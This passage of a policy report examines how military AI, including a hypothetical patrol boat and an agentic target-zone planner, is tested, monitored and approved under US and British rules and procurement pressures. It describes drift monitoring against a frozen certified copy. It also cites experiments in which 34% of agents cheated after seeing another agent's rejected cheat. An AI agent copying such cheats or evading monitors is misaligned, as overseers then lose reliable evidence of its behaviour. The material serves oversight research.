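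A second provision covers the state transition matrix, which describes how a system can move from one state to another. The patrol boat might have four states: navigating, recommending targets, engaging in the zone, and locked. Suppose an update lets it go straight from navigating to engaging if someone shoots at it on the way home. Such a change may require a new operational test of the whole system, even though the four states stay the same.

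Under the rule, the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides when a new state needs tests, and the directive specifies only that a new transition "may" require a full retest. The definition of a state is also hard to apply to an agent's memory. If the planner's behaviour depends on 40 remembered yes-or-no facts, it has more than a trillion possible states, too many to test individually. But if testers ignore memory, they miss the changes that most worry Richard and colleagues.

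Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, inputs and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Both requirements would suit the zone planner. Reprogramming might not be enough to correct it, though, because false information about a trawler could remain in its memory and in the notes of every agent it had shared that information with.

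The directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to the planner. It probably does not apply to Agent Network either if, as the department maintains, Agent Network only presents options. The navy would then have to retest the boat after a small change to its firing logic, but not after changes to the planner that determines where the boat fires, even if those changes happened every day.

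### Evidence with an expiry date and staged fielding

Richard and colleagues propose closing part of this gap by letting test evidence expire. A programme would state in advance which conditions invalidate its results, and name someone responsible for acting on them. The researchers found several precedents in other fields. In aviation and nuclear power, a measured change in behaviour can reopen an approval. A screening rule can determine which results remain valid after a software update. US medical regulators let manufacturers get approval in advance for a limited range of changes.

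To detect undeclared changes, a force could keep a frozen copy of the certified system and regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded version receives. The copy must stay fixed because week-to-week comparisons can miss slow drift. If an alarm sounds only when behaviour shifts by more than 3 percentage points from the week before, a planner that drifts by 2 points a week would move 40 points in 20 weeks without setting it off. Comparison with the frozen copy would reveal the drift, but some of it may be sensible adaptation to new information, so a person still has to review the cases where the two disagree.

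For the zone planner, the navy might decide that test results lapse after 90 days, when the supplier changes the model, when the planner gains a tool, or when its outputs differ from those of its frozen copy on more than 5% of a weekly sample, whichever comes first. The lapse would suspend the planner's recommendations until new tests are complete. The suspension is essential because the planner would otherwise stay in use without valid test results.

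Staged fielding limits the harm while this evidence accumulates. Richard and colleagues list it among the measures that continue into service, but they do not lay out the stages. The navy could first run the planner on live data while staff draw up zones without seeing its output. Next, staff would see its recommendation after completing their own. After that, the planner would make its recommendation first, but in only one harbour. Each stage should have a required result, and the navy should be as ready to move the planner back a stage as forward.

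### Does continuing evaluation let unready systems into service?

If evaluation never ends, a programme can always respond to a missing result by promising to collect it later, which is especially tempting on an aggressive timetable. Monitoring may not keep up either. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official with no direct role in Agent Network said that tracking how every agent performs across the military's many agent projects was a major challenge, and expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible.

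Detection can also come too late to stop other agents from copying the first bad plan. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

The argument for continuing evaluation after fielding is that some evidence exists only in service. Before fielding, nobody can observe what six months of real operations will leave in the planner's memory, or how an enemy will respond once it learns that the planner exists. A single approval before fielding doesn't avoid the problem, because the system keeps changing whether or not anyone tests it. On this view, continuing evaluation is stricter than permanent approval.

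The reply is right about memory and enemies, but it justifies postponing very little other evidence. Before a system is fielded, testers can measure run-to-run variance, attack the checker, insert faults between agents and count instances of cheating. They can also approximate a long memory by running the planner through six months of recorded traffic. A programme should therefore list each piece of evidence it wants to postpone and explain why it cannot collect it sooner, and the system is not ready if that list includes run-to-run variance.

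Use in service also provides evidence only if someone finds out what the right answer was. This is fairly easy for the zone planner, because within hours of a zone closing the navy can count the civilian vessels that entered it. For an agent that recommends striking a building, nobody may ever learn who was inside. Years of service could produce thousands of approvals but hardly any evidence of whether the recommendations were right, so a promise to keep evaluating the agent would not justify fielding it.

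## Procurement rules and the decision to field

Testers can measure how often the patrol boat fires on civilian vessels, but they do not decide whether the navy may use it. In the United States, military lawyers, senior Pentagon officials and the managers who control the money each make part of that decision. In 2026 the government has pressed them to decide faster, while the office that independently checks their evidence has had far fewer staff.

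### The approvals a US weapon needs

Before an armed force uses a new weapon, its lawyers check whether the law would prohibit it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires every state that has joined, including Britain, to carry out this legal weapons review. The United States has not joined, but it does so under its own policy. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target.

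For the patrol boat, only the last question is hard. The gun is ordinary, but the answer depends on the target-recognition software, so the lawyers need its error rates by day and at dusk. The law sets no threshold for those rates. The lawyers might reasonably approve the zone function for closed water and reject the same software for a busy harbour mouth. A written approval should therefore repeat the operating envelope, or a commander could take the approval as permission to use the boat anywhere.

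Autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09's upper tier go through a separate senior review. The Congressional Research Service lists the officials involved.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they could know about the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Start formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design, the written requirements and early simulations |
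| Field the weapon | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Results from trials, red teams and experiments with operators |
| Waive senior review for urgent military need | The deputy secretary | Whatever evidence exists on the day |

The early review is useful even though the boat does not exist yet, because the officials can still reject a limit of 1 in 60,000 as untestable and tell the navy to plan for closed water instead. If they learn of the problem only just before fielding, the navy will already have paid for the boats.

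A working group advises the three officials who can block an autonomous weapon from being fielded. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Defense Department created the group when it revised its autonomous weapons directive in January 2023. The group includes the department's general counsel, its chief digital and AI officer and the director of operational testing. The testing director can therefore warn the three officials that the evidence is weak, but cannot block the weapon. One of the three, the under secretary for acquisition, also runs the system responsible for delivering it.

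A waiver removes senior review but not the legal review or the directive's testing requirements. The danger is that officials will come to call any late programme "urgent". Congress has responded by requiring the department, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to notify it of any waiver. An earlier act requires notice within 30 days of a change to the directive, and another requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these requirements lets Congress stop a waiver, but a deputy secretary who expects questions from a committee may be slower to sign one.

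There appears to be no public count of senior reviews. The yearly reports go to the defence committees. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. If reviews are very rare, it may be because few such weapons exist or because programmes are designing theirs to qualify for exemptions. The department could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, approved, rejected and waived each year without revealing anything about how they work.

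Some officers have also misunderstood what the rules require. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. CSIS called him "simply wrong". The confusion persisted in June 2026, when a defence official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, and senior review exists because the department may approve weapons that select their own targets. The belief that such weapons are banned might keep an officer from ever proposing a useful defensive system, and might lead members of the public to think the evidence for these weapons does not matter.

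### The orders in NSPM-11

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 set deadlines for changing much of this. It said earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and slowed the adoption of AI. The main orders that affect testing and buying are below.

| Order | Due |
|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | 3 September 2026 |
| Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 |
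| Plan new secure computing centres and an AI test range | 3 September 2026 |
| Change buying procedures so that agencies can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers | 3 October 2026 |
| Submit standard TEVV methods for national security AI | 3 October 2026 |

The memorandum's order for standard test methods could help a navy more than its other orders. If every programme tests in its own way, an official cannot compare one boat's error rate with another's. But the methods go first to two White House officials, and the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate". An unpublished method might be good, but researchers outside government could not check it for mistakes.

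NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance had banned some uses of AI and required extra risk assessment and testing for those it classed as high-impact. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The privacy group EPIC was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Neither description gives enough weight to the memorandum's assurance duties, which require systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. However, the memorandum sets no thresholds for meeting these duties, although it sets deadlines for its orders to move faster.

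The department had not published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version still applies. The memorandum gives little idea of what a new version should contain. Its call for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command could support either stricter or looser rules.

Outsiders disagree about how much should change. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision an "inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 original. Just Security wanted tighter definitions but no overhaul. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that his team wrote it to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to care about reliability. Senator Ruben Gallego feared the department would move without thinking through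 the consequences. Senator Mike Rounds expected any policy to be outdated within six months.

Rounds's point is a good reason to keep technical detail out of the directive, but it does not apply to every provision. New models may well make a list of approved test methods obsolete in a year, but they will not change who should sign the approval or whether a system's builders should be the only ones to judge it.

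### The defence bill for 2027

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of the directive into law. A deputy secretary can change a directive with a signature, but a law binds later administrations until Congress amends it. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the committee's draft drew largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, whose text the Republican majority accepted into the main bill. The draft supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The table applies the draft's main requirements to the patrol boat.

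| The Senate draft would require | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment, and ultimate human responsibility for the use of force | Someone decides when and where the boat may fire, and answers for it |
| Supervision by human operators | An operator watches the boat while the zone is active |
| A way to intervene or end an engagement | The operator can stop the gun |
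| Fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control | Sailors can take over if the software fails |
| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | The display shows which vessel the boat is tracking |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | The log shows why the boat fired on a trawler |
| Compliance with international law, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy | Lawyers check the firing rule and the zone |
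| The existing senior review, with criteria for testing | The navy could not avoid the review through a change of policy |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | The navy reports the boat that almost fired, as well as the one that did |

Several of these requirements, including the general duty of supervision, are stricter than the directive, which permits weapons that nobody supervises once they are active. The draft would be hardest to satisfy under jamming, when the patrol boat's operator can neither watch nor intervene. A lawyer for the navy might argue that the boat complies because its designers included a radio link, but the navy would not need that argument if the boat locked its gun when the link failed.

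The incident repository may be the most valuable item, because a shared record would let the makers of one boat learn from another boat's failures. Estimating incident rates would also require a count of encounters.

The draft also prohibits using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have done. Other sections would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems and order a study of whether AI is eroding essential fighting skills. According to NOTUS, the department would also have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

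The House took a lighter approach. Its armed services committee told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its own policy, but let it decide how to address them. The House passed its version on 22 July.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. It was not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has several relevant sections in its title on research and testing:

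- Section 212 concerns deputy directors of operational testing and the availability of the test office's annual reports.
- Section 217 concerns a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs.
- Section 218 concerns an alternative test pathway for designated programmes.
- Section 226 concerns autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, the category that includes the patrol boat.

None of the headings in the testing title mentions senior review, human judgment or an incident repository. The repository in section 217 belongs to the centre that manages test ranges and is not obviously a record of accidents. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate's framework, which could easily appear outside the testing title. Congress put its last two reporting duties on autonomous weapons among the general provisions of their respective acts, in sections 1066 and 1061.

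### Cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon's director of operational testing independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to reorganise and shrink. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 civilian posts.

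The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results from January to June 2026 and found that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight. When work on a support contract stopped, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months. They also lost secure workspaces, which made it harder to oversee anything that depended on classified information. Liang reports that the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In the same year, the Senate committee proposed making the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

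GAO auditors paid particular attention to the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that lets programmes skip many traditional steps. The test office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told the auditors they worried that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

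That was a concern about what might happen, and GAO did not report that any service had done it. The other 95 or so programmes may still be tested, because the services run their own tests, but no one outside the service that wants the weapon evaluates the results. The patrol boat would still need senior review on the fast route, but the three officials might rely on a test report that only the navy had checked.

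Oversight of AI in particular is also thin. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. At the time, the department had 378 reported uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases respondents said no requirements matched the department's own principles for responsible AI, and that in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten selected cases cannot give a rate for all 378, but respondents who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system are unlikely to notice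 when it starts to fail.

### Contracts for "any lawful use"

A contract determines what the supplier must let the navy see and may forbid it to do. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

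NSPM-11 then made the general position official. It requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and evaluation, but must report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The rule also covers subcontractors' work, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

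The government has a serious argument for limiting suppliers' control over military AI. Elected officials, unlike software companies, answer to voters for how the country fights. A supplier that could disable a model during a battle would also be a military weakness, whatever its motives. The memorandum therefore requires that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to block, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

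The argument against barring suppliers from refusing lawful uses is that a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails. Using a general-purpose model to pick a patrol boat's targets could be lawful in some waters, but the model would still be unfit for the purpose if it mistook one trawler in 50 for an attacker. If the supplier cannot refuse the use, the navy must discover such failures itself, with fewer independent testers than before.

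A contract could satisfy both concerns. The navy could insist on deciding how it uses the model, while requiring the supplier to hand over its test results, list known failures and state in writing which uses it considers unsafe. An official who overruled that warning would do so knowingly. The memorandum's ban on unapproved changes would also help, since a supplier could not quietly replace the model behind the zone planner after the navy had tested it.

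Agencies have found such contracts difficult to write. GAO reports that officials at five agencies, including the Defense Department, named contract terms, data rights, early testing and continuous evaluation among their main problems in buying AI. The agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, so a programme office may omit a clause that an earlier one learned it needed.

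### A new command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon has also changed who buys uncrewed systems. Williams (2026, *Under new management*) reports that Hegseth ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the department's leadership. On 30 September, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*) describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. The command is meant to address a buying system that has not kept pace with technology, according to Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

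*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planning team must consult Congress about the command's buying powers by 31 December. The department intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. According to the team's memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

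A single command could improve testing by keeping one set of test data for every drone boat, buying enough boats to run trials in parallel, and making competing suppliers use the same fault messages. Shared fault messages might have prevented the collision off California. Scattered programmes rarely have the money for any of these measures.

The risk is that one organisation would write the requirement, set the schedule, and buy and use the boat. The approved mission includes the aim to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and does not mention testing. Mission statements are short, so the omission is not evidence of a plan to skip tests, but it does mean the independent check has to come from outside the command. The obvious candidate is the office that has just lost nearly 100 posts.

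### Gates that a programme can fail

To reduce delays, GAO wants programmes to provide more evidence near the start. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) argues that requiring mature technologies could allow faster delivery. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the findings, nearly half of the 40 programmes that entered the fast route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. A programme that starts this way still has to develop its technology, and the schedule leaves no time for that.

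The Pentagon usually judges maturity on a nine-level scale, on which a technology rises as engineers demonstrate it in more realistic conditions. The scale works well for engines but less well for trained networks, because one successful demonstration is weak evidence about rare errors, and retraining can bring back a fault that engineers had removed. A readiness gate for AI should therefore require error rates, the test conditions and the software version tested. The patrol boat might face four such gates.

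| Gate | Evidence the navy needs | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build | Written envelope, error limits and prohibitions, and a plan to collect test data the developers never see | Pay for prototypes |
| 2. Watch | Proof of the gun-lock software, and navigation trials with a safety crew | Run the targeting software among real traffic with the gun locked |
| 3. Recommend | No more than 1 wrong recommendation per 50 civilian vessels, and operators who reject at least 92% of those | Fire when an operator approves |
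| 4. Engage | No more than 1 attack per 600 civilian vessels in closed water, and a red team that failed to push the rate higher | Activate the zone function in closed water |

A gate works only if a programme can continue after failing it. If the budget depends on every boat passing gate 4 in March, failure means cancelled contracts and idle crews, and everyone involved will look for a reason to call the result good enough. The navy should plan for a boat that is useful at gate 3, where it might stay for years. A boat that gets new recognition software should go back to gate 2.

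### Procurement and assurance in Britain

Britain is under similar pressure. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for the ministry to sign contracts for major platforms within two years, upgrades within one year and rapid purchases of commercial technology within three months. The ministry can buy a drone in three months, but testing one for a lethal task at dusk takes longer. The timetable only covers signing contracts, so a project can still test afterwards if the contract pays for it and lets the ministry reject a system that fails.

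Under JSP 936, Britain bases the approving official's seniority on a system's ethical risk rating, rather than assigning specific autonomous weapons to three named officials as the United States does. This applies even to software such as the zone planner, which the American reviews would probably not cover. But Britain has no close counterpart to the Pentagon's operational test director, who reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. A British minister is therefore more likely to depend on evidence from the organisation that wants the system, or from a company that organisation has hired.

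The number of such companies is growing. A 2024 government study counted 524 firms in Britain supplying AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. Most of that market serves civilian customers. A firm that checks recruitment software for bias may have no staff with security clearance and none who know how a trawler appears on naval radar. CETaS found that defence organisations have too few specialists of their own, so the ministry will also struggle to tell good assessors from bad ones.

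Outside assessors also have an incentive to overlook serious faults if the boat's manufacturer chooses and pays them, because reporting those faults may lose them the next contract. The ministry could reduce this problem by choosing the assessor itself, paying it regardless of the result, and requiring it to hand over its raw data along with its conclusion. This costs more at first, but it gives the ministry evidence to show an accident inquiry.

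### Does slow testing cost more lives than it saves?

Supporters of faster fielding point to existing threats. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that when Hegseth issued a directive in October to speed up defences against drones, a spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would not put up with "slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat was changing so quickly. A corrected version in November was aimed at what Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, calls historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. If drones are hitting a base every week, each month of paperwork leads to casualties that test reports don't record.

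Counter-drone weapons are also the strongest case for fielding quickly, because an attacking drone has no crew and the weapon does not have to distinguish combatants from civilians. A mistake is still serious, since it may waste a missile or drop debris on a street. The case for speed is weaker for weapons that target people.

A rough calculation for the patrol boat shows what both sides get right. Suppose again that attackers kill six sailors a year without the boat and two with it, so a year's delay costs four lives. Suppose 60 civilian vessels a year stray into the closed zone and each mistaken attack kills three people. If the boat fires on civilian vessels at a rate p, it kills

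60 × 3 × p = 180p

bystanders a year. It kills as many people as it saves when 180p = 4, or p = 1 in 45.

To show at 95% confidence that the boat is better than that, testers need 134 trials without an error. They can stage 20 approaches a day in daylight and five an evening at dusk, so the trials take one week in daylight and 27 evenings at dusk. A boat with a true error rate of 1 in 6,000 would have about a 98% chance of passing. Testing to the full requirement of 1 in 600 at 99% confidence takes 139 days in daylight and 553 evenings at dusk.

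Supporters of speed are right that waiting for the last of the evidence can lead to deaths. Two years of dusk trials would mean about eight more sailors killed if the navy had no other way to protect them and only one boat to test. But the first week of testing adds very little to the expected deaths, and skipping it would be reckless, because an untested boat could easily have an error rate of 1 in 20 and kill nine bystanders a year while saving four sailors.

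The break-even rate of 1 in 45 is far too lax to be a standard for fielding, because the boat would attack a civilian crew about every nine months. The rate also depends on the threat. If the boat would save only one sailor a year, the rate falls to 1 in 180, and the first stage of testing grows to 538 clean trials, or 27 days and 108 evenings. A navy can therefore justify a shorter test by exaggerating the threat.

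Critics of rapid fielding add that combat is a bad place to finish testing because the enemy chooses the conditions, commanders are busy, and often nobody learns whether the software identified the target correctly. NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. A test of the whole process, from target list to strike, might have caught that error, but a test of the weapon's accuracy would not have, since an accurate weapon would also have hit the school.

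Some delays blamed on testing come from problems that were in the weapons before anyone tested them. In December 2025 GAO noted that programmes had identified problems discovered during testing as a source of delay. If a programme discovers in its final trials that the boat cannot recognise trawlers at dusk, it will lose a year. It might lose only a month if it tries a prototype camera on a few evenings at the start. GAO concluded that better test policies could make testing proactive instead of reactive. That would shorten the schedule without lowering the standard, but the services would need more testers early on, and the Pentagon has been cutting them.

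An urgent-need waiver could work the same way. After a week of successful daylight trials, a deputy secretary might let the navy use the zone function for 30 days in one closed stretch of water, only between sunrise and an hour before sunset. The dusk trials would continue on a second boat, and the permission would expire after the 30 days unless someone signed it again with the new results attached.
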